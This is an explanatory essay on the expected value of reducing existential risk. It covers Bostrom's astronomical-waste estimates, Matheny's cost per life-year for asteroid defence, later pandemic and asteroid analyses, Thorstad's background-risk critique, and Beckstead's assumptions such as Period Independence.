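# Bostrom, Matheny and Beckstead on the expected value of reducing existential risk

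## Bostrom's estimates of what a small fall in existential risk is worth

Between 2003 and 2013 Nick Bostrom, Jason Matheny and Nick Beckstead argued that lowering the chance of human extinction by even a tiny amount does an enormous amount of good. Humanity might last for millions or billions of years, they reasoned, and extinction this century would prevent all the people who could live after that from ever existing. Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, estimated how much a small fall in the risk is worth. Matheny, a policy researcher, estimated the cost of one way to achieve such a fall, and Beckstead, also a philosopher, set out the moral assumptions behind the calculation. Their work became one of the main supports of longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, and it has drawn some charitable money away from global health.

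The argument uses expected value, which is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A one-in-ten chance of saving a hundred lives has an expected value of ten lives. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, so a permanent worldwide tyranny would count as an existential catastrophe even if people survived it. Realistic changes in these risks are small, so it helps to measure them in basis points, each of which is one hundredth of a percentage point, or a probability of 0.0001. The good done by reducing risk by one basis point is a separate question from how many dollars that reduction costs.

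Whether people who may never exist should count is a moral question. On the total view, adding a good life to the world makes it better. On a person-affecting view, only the welfare of people who already exist or will exist anyway matters, so creating extra happy people is no benefit in itself. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the biggest difference between peace and the 99 per cent war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was far bigger. Survivors of the 99 per cent war could rebuild over some centuries, and Earth may stay habitable for another billion years, but nobody would live through any of that time if the war killed everyone.

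### Speed and safety in *Astronomical Waste*

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated the size of the future that Parfit had in mind. He begins with the loss from delay in settling space, which occurs even without a catastrophe. Stars are already giving off energy that an advanced civilisation could use to support people with good lives, so each year of delay loses all the lives that this energy could have supported.

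To size the loss, Bostrom takes the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, and puts its stars at about 10¹³. On one estimate that he cites, planet-sized computers around a single star could draw enough power for 10⁴² operations per second. A human brain performs 10¹⁷ or fewer. The supercluster could therefore run

10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸

simulated human minds at a time. If each of them lives for about a century, a century's delay forgoes about 10³⁸ lives, which Bostrom converts to roughly 10²⁹ per second.

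Bostrom also gives a figure for biological humans, since many readers will object to counting simulated minds as people. If ten billion people lived around each star, there would be 10²³ people at once, and over ten trillion potential lives would be lost per second. He mentions a much larger published guess of 10⁴⁶ lives per century, based on the rate at which entropy increases, but prefers not to rely on it because no known technology comes close to using all that energy. The exact figure doesn't matter to him as long as it is huge.

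Bostrom concludes that standard utilitarians, who judge acts by the total well-being they produce, should make reducing existential risk their priority "number one, two, three and four". He puts it ahead of speeding up technology, even if a second's delay loses ten trillion lives, because extinction would lose the whole future rather than a small part of it. Suppose the future lasts a billion years and every year is equally good. A delay of ten million years then loses 1 per cent of its value, and lowering existential risk by one percentage point gains the same amount in expectation. Galaxies last for billions of years, so the break-even delay is longer still, and Bostrom says that a reduction of one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years. What people do now could plausibly shift the date of settlement by years or decades at most.

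By the same arithmetic, reducing existential risk by one basis point is worth a delay of 100,000 years. If 10²³ biological people live in each of ten million centuries, the same reduction saves 10²⁶ lives in expectation.

Bostrom's conclusion requires only that a theory of value add up benefits across people, at least in large part, and not count later benefits for much less than earlier ones, so it does not depend on strict utilitarianism. He allows for "some degree" of discounting, though it would have to be very mild. At a constant discount rate of 1 per cent a year, the kind of rate economists routinely use, an endless future is worth about as much as a hundred years of the present.

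### If only existing people count

Bostrom also considers the view that merely possible people don't count. Suppose nobody now alive will live long enough to enjoy the settlement of space. Extinction would then be bad because it would cut existing lives short, by an average of 40 years for each of six billion people, the world's population when he wrote. The loss would be 240 billion life-years. Cutting the risk of extinction by one basis point (0.01 percentage points) would therefore save an expected 24 million life-years, about the same as saving 600,000 people with 40 years left to live. On these assumptions, Bostrom puts extinction in the same range as world poverty, hunger and disease. He considers preventing it very important, but not enough to outweigh everything else, so a donor should give where she can do the most good.

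He then partly retracts this. A breakthrough in medicine, or the sudden acceleration of technology that some futurists call a singularity, might let some people alive now survive until humanity has settled the stars. Because technological forecasts have a poor record, Bostrom thinks it would be unreasonable to put the chance of this below, say, 1 per cent. One per cent of an astronomically large benefit can still be astronomically large. This argument is weaker than the rest of the paper, since it works only if a person's billionth year is worth about as much as her fiftieth, and Bostrom admits that it is not obvious whether it is.

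The advice also changes if the benefits must go to existing people, because it then matters how soon they arrive, and the risk of extinction must be weighed against the risk that everyone dies of old age while waiting. On the total view there is no such conflict, and safety always takes priority. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) quantifies the trade-off on the person-affecting view. He compares a remaining life expectancy of 40 years with about 1,400 years if AI far beyond human ability were to hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching such a system at once raises the life expectancy of people now alive if (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where x is the chance that it kills everyone. This is true for any x below about 97 per cent. The calculation leaves out future generations, so it does not affect the 2003 case for safety on the total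 view.

### A trillion lives per basis point

Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, made the case again without assuming space travel or simulated minds. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people throughout, there will be 10¹⁸ years of human life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. Reducing the risk of losing them by a millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, has an expected gain of 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives, which Bostrom described as "a hundred times the value of a million human lives". A reduction of one basis point is ten thousand times larger, so it is worth 10¹² lives, more than a hundred times the number of people alive today.

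Another example in the paper again includes minds that run on computers, for which Bostrom gives a lower bound of 10⁵² lives. He supposes that this bound has a 1 per cent chance of being right, and considers reducing risk by one billionth of one billionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰. He values this reduction at a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10²⁰. But 1 per cent of 10⁵² is 10⁵⁰, and 10⁵⁰ × 10⁻²⁰ is 10³⁰, so the printed figure is ten billion times too small. This correction comes from multiplying Bostrom's own inputs, not from his critics. The error does not weaken his conclusion, which suggests how little the exact numbers matter when they are this large.

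Bostrom derives from these sums a rule of thumb called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He does not offer it as an absolute principle, since morality has other ends besides preventing such catastrophes. He also warns in a note that theories that add up value across people have unresolved problems with infinite values and extremely small chances. This warning deserves more prominence, because 10⁻²⁰ is an extremely small chance.

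Will MacAskill and Guive Assadi, in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), object to the maxipok rule itself. They think it assumes that nearly every future is either close to worthless or close to the best possible. If different groups end up with shares of the world's resources and use them differently, many futures will fall in between, and improving one of them could matter a great deal. Beckstead criticised maxipok on related grounds in 2013.

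Bostrom does not estimate the cost of reducing existential risk in either of his two papers, or name a programme that would lower the risk by a millionth of a percentage point. A donor therefore cannot tell from his figures whether a million dollars would reduce the risk by 10⁻⁸ or 10⁻¹⁸. Matheny tried to estimate such a cost in his work on asteroids.

### This century's risk and the risk over all time

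Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ lives requires humanity to survive this century and nearly ten million more. David Thorstad, a philosopher then at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, bases an objection on this in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023). He points out that the 10⁻⁸ in Bostrom's calculation must be a cut in cumulative risk, the chance that a catastrophe happens at any point in the billion years. People alive today can mostly affect the risk in their own century, and perhaps in a few centuries after it.

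If the risk in each century is r, the chance of surviving ten million centuries is (1 − r) to the power of ten million. For that chance to reach 10⁻⁸, r has to be about 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ (Thorstad gives 1.6 × 10⁻⁶), or less than two in a million per century. Many people who work on existential risk put this century's risk at 15 to 20 per cent. If risk is constant, then, achieving this seemingly tiny reduction in existential risk would require cutting the risk per century by a factor of about 100,000.

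How much is left for an effort that lowers the risk in this century only? Thorstad answers with a simple model, which Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, credits to the philosopher Toby Ord and to Thomas Adamczewski. Assume that every century of human existence has the same value v, that every century carries the same risk of extinction r, and that nothing of value happens after extinction. Humanity survives i centuries with probability (1 − r)ⁱ, so the expected value of the future is

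v[(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r)/r.

With r at 20 per cent, this is the value of just four centuries. Now suppose that someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves later centuries as they were. The chance of getting through this century rises from 1 − r to 1 − (1 − f)r. Every term in the sum contains that chance once, so the future is now worth v[1 − (1 − f)r]/r, and the gain is

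v[1 − (1 − f)r]/r − v(1 − r)/r = fv.

Because r cancels out, halving a 20 per cent risk is worth exactly as much as halving a 2 per cent risk, and abolishing this century's risk altogether gains only one century's worth of value. Abolishing the risk saves humanity with probability r, but a saved humanity can expect to last only about 1/r centuries, counting this one, before something else destroys it.

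A reduction of one basis point is absolute, so fr is 0.0001 and the gain is 0.0001 × v/r. Bostrom assumes an Earth with 10⁹ lives in each century. If r is 20 per cent, cutting this century's risk by one basis point is worth 0.0001 × 10⁹ ÷ 0.2 = 5 × 10⁵ lives. Bostrom's estimate of a trillion lives is two million times as large.

Half a million lives is still a lot, and it is close to the 600,000 shortened lives from the person-affecting calculation. The similarity is partly accidental, because Bostrom counted six billion people in that calculation and only one billion per century in this one. With six billion in every century, the model gives three million. Even so, if risk stays this high permanently, future generations add surprisingly little to the case for protecting people already alive. Reducing risk by a basis point is also worth less if one thinks the world is more dangerous. Someone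 who puts the risk at 0.2 per cent per century should value that reduction a hundred times more highly than someone who puts it at 20 per cent.

Thorstad calls the danger that remains after a successful intervention "background risk". Preventing an engineered pandemic, for example, still leaves the risk of a nuclear war, or of a worse pandemic in the following century. Thorstad calculates that background risk reduces Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives to an expected 4 × 10⁹ if the risk is 20 per cent per century, and to 10¹² if it is 0.1 per cent.

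In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad considers what happens if later centuries are better or more populous than this one. This growth adds a great deal to the value of reducing risk when the risk is already low, but very little when it is high. In the simple model, which has no growth, cutting a 20 per cent risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century. If value grows in proportion to the number of centuries, the same cut is worth half a century, and if value grows with the square of that number, it is worth 4.5 centuries. With squared growth and a risk of 0.02 per cent, cutting the risk by a tenth is worth about five million centuries.

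He also doubts that the population will stay steady. Birth rates are below replacement level in most rich countries and falling elsewhere, and the economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project that only about thirty billion more people will ever be born if such rates persist. A basis point of thirty billion is three million lives. Thorstad's case is weaker here, because extending today's birth rates over thousands of years is at least as speculative as assuming a steady billion, and even a modest chance that the trend reverses would restore much of the expected total.

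### Whether the danger will pass

The simple model assumes that risk stays constant forever, which many people who are worried about this century do not expect. The astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils" in which a species gains the power to destroy itself before it learns to manage that power. If humanity survives this period, risk may drop and stay low.

Bostrom's reasons for expecting something like this involve what he calls technological maturity, a state in which humanity has nearly as much productive power and control over nature as is feasible. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he considers the possibility that advanced AI might put civilisation under a single authority able to manage existential risks. More recently, he has suggested that AI with the right goals could help prevent wars and counter new biological weapons. He has also written, more tentatively, that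 an optimist could expect humanity's "sanity level" to rise over this century.

Thorstad's formula for this case is simple enough to use. Let the danger last N centuries, counting this one, with risk r in each, and let V be the value of the safe future that follows. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f then gains

fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + fr(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹V.

The last term is the one that can grow large. It multiplies the absolute cut in risk by the chance of surviving the other dangerous centuries and by the value of safety. The table applies the formula to Bostrom's billion people, with a 20 per cent risk in each dangerous century, and shows how many lives it is worth to cut this century's risk by one basis point.

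| Risk per century after the danger has passed | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8 × 10⁶ | 1.8 × 10⁶ | 5 × 10⁵ |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 × 10⁷ | 1.4 × 10⁷ | 5 × 10⁵ |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8 × 10⁸ | 1.3 × 10⁸ | 5 × 10⁵ |
| 1 in 10 million | 8 × 10¹¹ | 1.3 × 10¹¹ | 1.8 × 10⁷ |

Bostrom's figure of a trillion is nearly right if the period of danger is short and the period after it is extraordinarily safe. Thorstad doubts that anyone has given good grounds for expecting both. Some hope that humanity will become wiser and more united. If all countries merged into one, a government that now answers for 5 per cent of the world's people would answer for twenty times as many. For India or China, which each hold more than 15 per cent, the factor would be less than seven. Thorstad thinks risk has to fall by far more than twentyfold. Settling other planets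 would protect against asteroids and volcanoes, but natural risks are a small part of the total. Ord puts all natural risk over the next century at one in ten thousand and total existential risk at one in six. A pathogen or a hostile AI could also reach the settlements.

Thorstad rates Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument most highly. In Aschenbrenner's economic model, societies spend more on safety as they grow richer, until risk falls towards zero. Thorstad replies that consumption drives the risk in this model, whereas the dangers people fear most come from new technology. He also objects that the model assumes societies will divide their spending in the best possible way, which governments have not yet done.

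These are good reasons for doubt, but they don't address the possibility that AI will end the dangerous period, which is the route Bostrom's expectation most depends on. *High risk, low reward* sets that possibility aside in a footnote, as too big a question for one paper. Thorstad called the time of perils "probably false" in his 2022 draft, but in the later version he says only that the arguments for it are inconclusive, which seems more accurate.

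Bostrom's argument may hold even if the evidence that existential risk will fall greatly is inconclusive. In the online discussion of *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Ord replied to Thorstad that nobody has to bring about this fall by their own efforts. There only has to be some chance that it will happen. The nautilus family has lasted some 500 million years, so risks of around one in a billion per year do occur in nature, and Ord suggests that even a one-in-a-million chance of humanity reaching that level would be enough.

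One in a billion per year is one in ten million per century, the bottom row of the table. On the 2013 numbers, a one-in-a-million chance of the best case in that row adds about 800,000 lives to the value of a basis point. That roughly doubles or triples Thorstad's half million, but the total is still far below a trillion. A one-in-ten chance adds 80 billion lives. Ord's reply may well succeed, but its success depends on his own estimate of the chance, which is much higher than one in a million.

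*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (2025) makes the same reply with more generous odds. It assumes a 10 per cent chance that near-zero risk is possible, and a 10 per cent chance that humanity, once saved, lasts long enough to reach it. Together these divide the value by a hundred, from a trillion to ten billion, which is still twenty thousand times the simple model's answer. One commenter objected that the case for reducing risk now also assumes that some technology can remove nearly every other danger, which people who do not believe in superintelligence will not grant.

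Much of the value in estimates like Bostrom's comes from unlikely futures in which humanity lasts for an immensely long time. Ord concedes that there is "a decent case" against comparing such prospects by their expected value at all.

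## Matheny's price for preventing extinction by asteroid

Health economists use cost-effectiveness analysis to compare programmes by how much each one spends to add a year to somebody's life. In *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, Matheny (2007) applied this method to preventing extinction, adding an estimate of the cost to Bostrom's account of the benefit. His example is a system to find and deflect large asteroids heading for Earth. Asteroids make up a tiny part of total existential risk, but astronomers know roughly how often they hit, while nobody knows how often engineered pandemics would occur.

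### From $20 billion to $2.50

Matheny supposes that humanity would otherwise last another 1.6 million years with a steady population of 10 billion. The future then holds

10¹⁰ people × 1.6 × 10⁶ years = 1.6 × 10¹⁶ life-years.

He puts the chance of an extinction-level impact this century at one in a million, and supposes that a $20 billion system would halve it. The expected gain is

1.6 × 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × ½ = 8 × 10⁹ life-years,

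and $20 billion divided by 8 billion life-years is $2.50 each.

Some of the inputs are better supported than others. One in a million per century amounts to one impact every hundred million years, which is close to the historical rate for objects 10 kilometres across, the size of the one that killed the dinosaurs. The 1.6 million years is about how long our extinct relative *Homo erectus* lasted, but it may be a poor guide to how long a species with nuclear weapons will last. Ten billion is near the level at which UN demographers expect population to settle by 2100, but nobody can forecast population for a million years after that. The halving is an assumption, as is the idea that such an impact would kill everyone.

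Matheny compared his result of $2.50 per life-year with American health spending, where programmes commonly pay more than $100,000 for a life-year. He did not compare it with the best global-health charities, whose price Thorstad puts at about $100 per life-year. The $2.50 is lower than that too, but Matheny also gave a more cautious figure, which assumes that humanity has only 1,000 years left. In that case the system saves 5 million life-years at $4,000 each, which is still far less than American programmes commonly pay but forty times the charities' price.

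### Discounting future lives

This calculation counts a life-year in the distant future the same as one today. Economists usually discount later benefits, and Matheny examines whether their reasons apply to human lives. One reason is that people prefer to have good things sooner, but that preference is about their own lives and hardly entitles them to treat other people's lives as less important because those people are born later. Discounting lives at 5 per cent a year would also mean that one life today outweighs a billion lives 500 years from now, which is hard to accept. Economists also discount because later generations will probably be richer and will benefit less from an extra dollar. That is a good reason to discount money but not lives, because existence is worth no less to someone born in a thousand years than to someone born next year.

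Uncertainty about survival is a better reason to discount future benefits, since nobody benefits in a century that humanity doesn't reach. Matheny answers that the estimate of how long humanity will last should already include this uncertainty, so adding a discount rate counts the same danger twice. He still reports how discounting changes the price.

| Discount rate per year | Cost per life-year |
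|---|---|
| None | $2.50 |
| Declining over time | $140.65 |
| 1 per cent | $40,000 |
| 3 per cent | $120,000 |
| 5 per cent | $200,000 |

A short calculation reproduces the 1 per cent row. Ten billion life-years every year for ever, discounted at 1 per cent, are worth 10¹⁰ ÷ 0.01 = 10¹² life-years today. The system cuts the risk of losing them by one in two million, which saves 500,000 life-years, at $20 billion ÷ 500,000 = $40,000 each. The calculation can leave out the 1.6 million years because, at this rate, the first 500 years supply more than 99 per cent of the value. The result is therefore almost the same whether humanity lasts for a thousand years or a million.

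Discounting at a constant rate therefore comes close to ignoring future generations. If we count only the people in Bostrom's person-affecting calculation, the system costs about $167,000 per life-year, which is between the costs in the 3 and 5 per cent rows.

Matheny's point about double counting seems right, but it depends heavily on 1.6 million years being a fair expectation. *The discount rate is not zero*, an online essay, discounts only for the risk of catastrophe and arrives at another 8,200 years, which would raise the price to about $490. In the simple model of constant risk from the previous section, with a 20 per cent risk of extinction per century, the price is $8,000. The Stern Review, the British government's study of the economics of climate change, put the chance of extinction at 0.1 per cent a year, which implies an expected 1,000 years and the earlier price of $4,000.

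*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, points out that constant rates like these have an odd consequence. At 0.1 per cent a year, humanity has less than one chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000 years, and nobody knows enough to be that sure. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the yearly risk stays at 0.1 per cent forever, and a 10 per cent chance that it stays at one in a million. The expected future is then about 101,000 years, nearly all of it from the low-risk case, and the price of a life-year falls to $40. Similar reasoning leads some economists to use a rate that declines over time. For a reader who is unsure how long humanity will last, Matheny's $140.65 is probably a better figure than $2.50 or $40,000.

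### The same sum for pandemics

A decade later, Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, used Matheny's estimate of future life-years, rounded to 10¹⁶, but considered pandemics instead of asteroids. The World Bank had estimated that bringing human and animal health systems worldwide up to minimum international standards would cost $1.9 billion to $3.4 billion a year and prevent at least a fifth of pandemics. Millett and Snyder-Beattie put the cost of a century of such protection at $250 billion. They assumed that it would reduce the risk of extinction by only 1 per cent of its current level, since anyone who designed a disease to kill everybody would design it to defeat medicine.

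The hard part is the risk itself, which they estimate in several ways. Participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford gave a median chance of 2 per cent that an engineered pandemic would end humanity by 2100. On that figure the price is

$250 billion ÷ (0.02 × 10¹⁶ × 0.01) = 12.5 cents per life-year.

The same participants' figure for natural pandemics, 0.05 per cent, gives a price of $5. Another estimate multiplies the rate of accidents in research on dangerous flu strains by a one-in-10,000 chance that a resulting pandemic would cause human extinction. This gives $31 to $1,600, though Millett and Snyder-Beattie admit that the one in 10,000 is "somewhat arbitrary". They also extrapolate from the statistics of past attacks and wars to events that kill five billion people, and assume that a tenth of these lead to extinction, which gives $18 to $50.

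They conclude that preventing extinction is at least 100 times as cost-effective as standard biosecurity. This is less impressive than it sounds, because they assume that preventing small attacks would also cost the full $250 billion, while conceding that cheaper ways exist. Their figures discounted at 5 per cent a year are more informative. The survey's estimates still give $1,300 to $52,000 per life-year, within the range that rich countries pay for healthcare. The war and terrorism statistics give $190,000 to $500,000, and the laboratory accidents give up to $16 million. They accept that ordinary healthcare is the better purchase at those prices.

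Background risk raises the price similarly, even without discounting. Thorstad calculates that if existential risk from all sources is 20 per cent per century and the spending lowers it only in this century, the price rises from $18–$50 to $35,000–$100,000.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie also give the cost of Matheny's asteroid system as $1 billion. This looks like a slip, since at $1 billion those 8 billion life-years would cost 12.5 cents each, and the $2.50 per life-year they quote requires a cost of $20 billion.

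### Asteroids after the search

In *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?*, Newberry (2021) estimated the cost of the asteroid search that astronomers had actually carried out since the mid-1990s. The table compares Newberry's inputs with Matheny's and converts Matheny's life-years into lives of 100 years.

| Input | Matheny | Newberry |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a very large impact per century | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1.5 million |
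| Chance that the impact kills everyone | 100 per cent (implied) | 1 per cent |
| Share of the danger that the programme removes | 50 per cent | 5 per cent |
| Future lives at stake | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁴ |
| Cost of the programme | $20 billion | $600 million |
| Cost per life | $250 | $18,000 |

A search without a deflection system is far cheaper, but the saving cannot make up for the second and third rows, which together reduce the benefit by a factor of 1,000. There is little evidence for either of Newberry's percentages, and he describes the 5 per cent as a placeholder. Still, people live in so many places and can store so much food that a 1 per cent chance of extinction seems nearer the truth than certain extinction.

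Newberry also calculates the cost per life saved without counting future generations. An asteroid between 1 and 10 kilometres across hits in about one century out of 5,000 and might kill 1.9 billion people. If advance warning removes 5 per cent of that danger, the search saved lives at about $31,600 each. American agencies value a life at around $9 million, so by their standards the search was worth paying for on this basis alone.

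It was also largely successful, which changes the price of doing more. By 2013, NASA was reporting that astronomers had found every near-Earth asteroid as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs, according to Open Philanthropy's *Asteroid Detection*. Toby Ord now puts the chance of a 10-kilometre asteroid hitting Earth in the next century at one in 150 million. At that risk, with Matheny's other inputs unchanged, the $20 billion system would cost $375 per life-year.

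Newberry estimates that finding any remaining undetected asteroids would cost $1.2 billion and save lives at just under $1,800 each. But that calculation leaves out the 1 per cent chance that an impact by one would cause human extinction and the 5 per cent chance that detection would prevent it. Including both raises the cost 2,000-fold, to about $3.6 million per life.

*The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) does apply both percentages, and repeats the calculation for futures of very different sizes. Its pandemic row reuses Millett and Snyder-Beattie's $250 billion programme, with a one-in-22,000 risk of extinction this century. The figures are expected lives saved per $100.

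| Programme | 10²⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early asteroid search | 500 million | 500 | 0.05 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Stronger health systems against pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |

In the smallest of these futures, which is close to Matheny's, the early search saved a life for $2,000. This is lower than Newberry's $18,000 mainly because Greaves and MacAskill use a cost of $71 million, the total up to 2012. Thorstad credits them with a price of 14 cents per life, now a well-known number, but their 2021 inputs give 20 cents for the middle future and far less than a cent for the largest. The 14 cents may come from dividing the whole $71 million by 500 million lives, which would be a mistake because the 500 million lives are the return on each $100.

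The most recent work hardly concerns extinction. Palley, Jose and colleagues' *Evaluating Investments in Asteroid Detection Technologies to Prevent Catastrophic Impacts on Earth*, forthcoming in *Management Science*, uses a decision tree with more than 200 branches to value two new telescopes. It finds that asteroids of 140 metres or less now pose a greater combined threat than those of 500 metres or more, according to *Evaluating Investments in Asteroid Detection*, a summary from the Darden School of Business, part of the university where one of the team teaches. Astronomers have located nearly all the large asteroids but almost none of an estimated 150,000 small ones, any of which could destroy a city. The Vera Rubin Observatory in Chile, at $700 million, is worth its cost if a life is worth more than $1.18 million. Adding a space telescope for another $800 million is worthwhile if a life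 is worth more than $3 million. The US road-safety agency values a life at $14.2 million, and by that standard both telescopes are worth their cost, though a charity that saves a life for a few thousand dollars saves far more lives per dollar.

### Whether killing everyone differs in kind

Matheny sees a discontinuity between risks that threaten 99 per cent of humanity and risks that threaten all of it, which is Parfit's point about the two wars. This discontinuity depends on the survivors' descendants filling the Earth again. In *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, Alexandrie and Eden (2023) grant the ethical assumptions, including the total view and a zero discount rate, but find that economists' models of population mostly do not predict that recovery.

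Suppose a plague kills half the world and leaves everything else intact. Each survivor has twice as much land and machinery to work with, so wages and wealth rise. In the model that goes back to Thomas Malthus, natural resources limit the population, and richer parents have more children until the population returns to its old limit. The population therefore recovers completely in this model, so extinction still has its special status.

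If social norms determine how many children people want, however, the extra wealth does not change that number, and the population stays 50 per cent lower than it would have been. A catastrophe that kills 99 per cent of people then destroys 99 per cent of the future, and killing the last 1 per cent matters no more than killing any other 1 per cent.

In Gary Becker and Robert Barro's model, the one economists most often use for modern birth rates, higher wages have two opposing effects on birth rates. Parents can afford more children, but they also lose more income when they take time away from work. When Alexandrie and Eden put standard values into the model, the population partly recovers from losses below about 13 per cent, while larger losses grow over time. They warn against reading much into those numbers.

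To turn this into advice for donors, they assume that governments care only about people alive now and have divided their safety budgets so that the last dollar spent on each risk protects the same number of present lives. A donor who cares about the long run then needs only one ratio to compare risks, the share of all lives lost in the long run divided by the share of present lives lost. This ratio is 1 for extinction (100 per cent over 100 per cent) and close to 0 for a catastrophe followed by full recovery. Any risk with a ratio of 1 or more is at least as good a target as extinction. The assumption about governments is doubtful, since Matheny and his successors argue that governments neglect extinction risks even when only people alive today are counted.

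A war that destroys half of all factories along with half of all people also has a ratio of 1, and in the Becker–Barro model this holds whatever numbers are chosen. Each survivor has the same wealth and wages as before, so parents have no economic reason to change the size of their families, and the loss is permanent. The same argument applies to adding people and capital together. Alexandrie and Eden imagine saving a life with bed nets for $5,000 and adding $40,000 of capital, roughly the world average per person, for a total of $45,000. If the person's descendants then replace themselves for as long as humanity lasts, Matheny's future contains one extra person for 1.6 million years. The cost is just under 3 cents per life-year, about one-ninetieth of the cost of his asteroid system. With Greaves and MacAskill's 10²⁴ future lives, Alexandrie and Eden get 2.75 × 10¹¹ lives per $100, more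 than a thousand times the figure for pandemics.

They do not ask anyone to believe this estimate, which requires the Becker–Barro model to hold indefinitely. That model also does not fit the scenarios behind the 10²⁴, which multiply how long civilisation lasts by the number of people its resources can support, and so describe populations at a ceiling. Under a ceiling, Malthus's model applies, and one extra family today makes no difference to the size of the population a million years from now. The thousandfold lead disappears if more than 99.9 per cent of expected future lives are in futures with such a ceiling, which seems quite possible when the largest scenarios dominate the total. *The discount rate is not zero* gives a more modest estimate that saving one life today affects another 93 people over the rest of human history.

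Malthus's model fits modern birth rates badly, since families have shrunk as incomes have grown. Alexandrie and Eden allow that it could apply again, either because evolution favours people who want large families or because machine labour multiplies until it runs short of energy or land. Even then, preventing the permanent loss of farmland would have the same ratio of 1 as preventing extinction, because it would keep the population ceiling from falling.

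An online commentary on the 2025 book version of *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* objects that nobody can buy protection against a catastrophe of one particular size. Spending on pandemic preparedness lowers the chance of a mild epidemic, a terrible one and one that causes extinction, so any real programme's ratio is an average over all of them. The commentary concedes that this blurs the case for programmes to prevent extinction as much as the case against them. The objection does not defeat the argument about capital, which is enough to show that Matheny's discontinuity is a prediction about birth rates and could be false.

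Matheny had a different reason for governments not to move all their spending on AIDS and world hunger into asteroid defence, even if it saves life-years at $2.50 each. He argued that programmes that make people healthier and more content probably also reduce the chance of global war and catastrophic terrorism, so they belong in any portfolio of projects to prevent extinction. He didn't estimate the size of this effect, so his argument doesn't establish that hunger relief deserves a large share of the money. Diminishing returns are a stronger reason. By Greaves and MacAskill's figures, a dollar spent finding the remaining large asteroids does less than a thousandth as much good as a dollar spent on the early search.

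## Beckstead's account of the assumptions behind the calculation

Bostrom and Matheny both add up the good in every future century as if each century counted equally. Beckstead tries to justify this assumption in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), his doctoral dissertation in philosophy at Rutgers University. His argument, a short version of which he published in 2019, has five steps.

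1. Our descendants could still be around in a million years, or even in trillions.
2. If so, the future has an astronomically large expected value.
3. Some things that humanity could do would change the course of that future by an amount that isn't ridiculously small. Making it one millionth better would be enough.
4. If the future is that valuable and we can change it by that much, then what matters most for the world as a whole is doing what is best for its long-run course.
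5. Therefore, this is what matters most.

Beckstead uses "humanity" to include any successors whose lives have value, and "matters" to cover only good and bad consequences, not duties or justice. He says he doesn't have great confidence in the conclusion, but he thinks it could well be true and that most thoughtful people give it less credence than they should.

### Ten billion expected years

Nobody knows how likely humanity is to last until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, in about a billion years. Beckstead argues that a probability below 1 per cent or above 99 per cent would require more certainty about the future than anyone can reasonably have, so he uses 1 per cent as a cautious figure. If our descendants do last that long, he gives them at least a 1 per cent chance of settling other star systems and surviving until the last stars burn out. The expected length of the future is then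 at least

0.01 × 0.01 × 100 trillion years = 10 billion years.

(The dissertation prints "10 trillion" at one point in this calculation, but it uses 100 trillion later, and only that gives 10 billion.)

Reducing existential risk by one basis point is therefore worth a million years of civilisation, or 10,000 centuries. If a billion people live on Earth at a time, as Bostrom assumes, that is 10¹³ lives, ten times Bostrom's own estimate. Nearly all of this value comes from the possibility of settling space. Without that possibility, the expected future is 10 million years, and the same reduction is worth 1,000 years.

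The argument against very low probabilities is weaker than it looks, because the answer depends on how one divides the question. If someone asked directly whether our descendants will last 100 trillion years, the same reasoning would give at least 1 per cent rather than 1 per cent of 1 per cent, and a basis point would be worth a hundred times more. By giving humanity a 1 per cent chance of lasting a billion years, Beckstead also takes a side in the dispute with Thorstad. A constant risk would have to be below one in two million per century to leave humanity that chance, so Beckstead is in effect assuming that the dangerous period may end.

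### The four assumptions

To value such a long future, Beckstead imagines a computer program that takes a possible history of the world, cuts it into periods of a century or more, scores each period and adds up the scores. This method requires four assumptions, which he offers as a good approximation, not a complete theory of value.

Beckstead calls the most important assumption Period Independence: by and large, how much a good century adds to history does not depend on how well other centuries go. For example, world leaders might decide to build an asteroid defence for the sake of future generations. Scientists might then discover that people from an unreachable part of the universe planted life on Earth, and that a great many of these people had wonderful lives. It would be odd for the leaders to cancel the project because the universe has already had plenty of good lives. Without Period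 Independence, later centuries might add less and less value. If those after the first million years added nothing, reducing existential risk by one basis point would be worth at most one century instead of 10,000.

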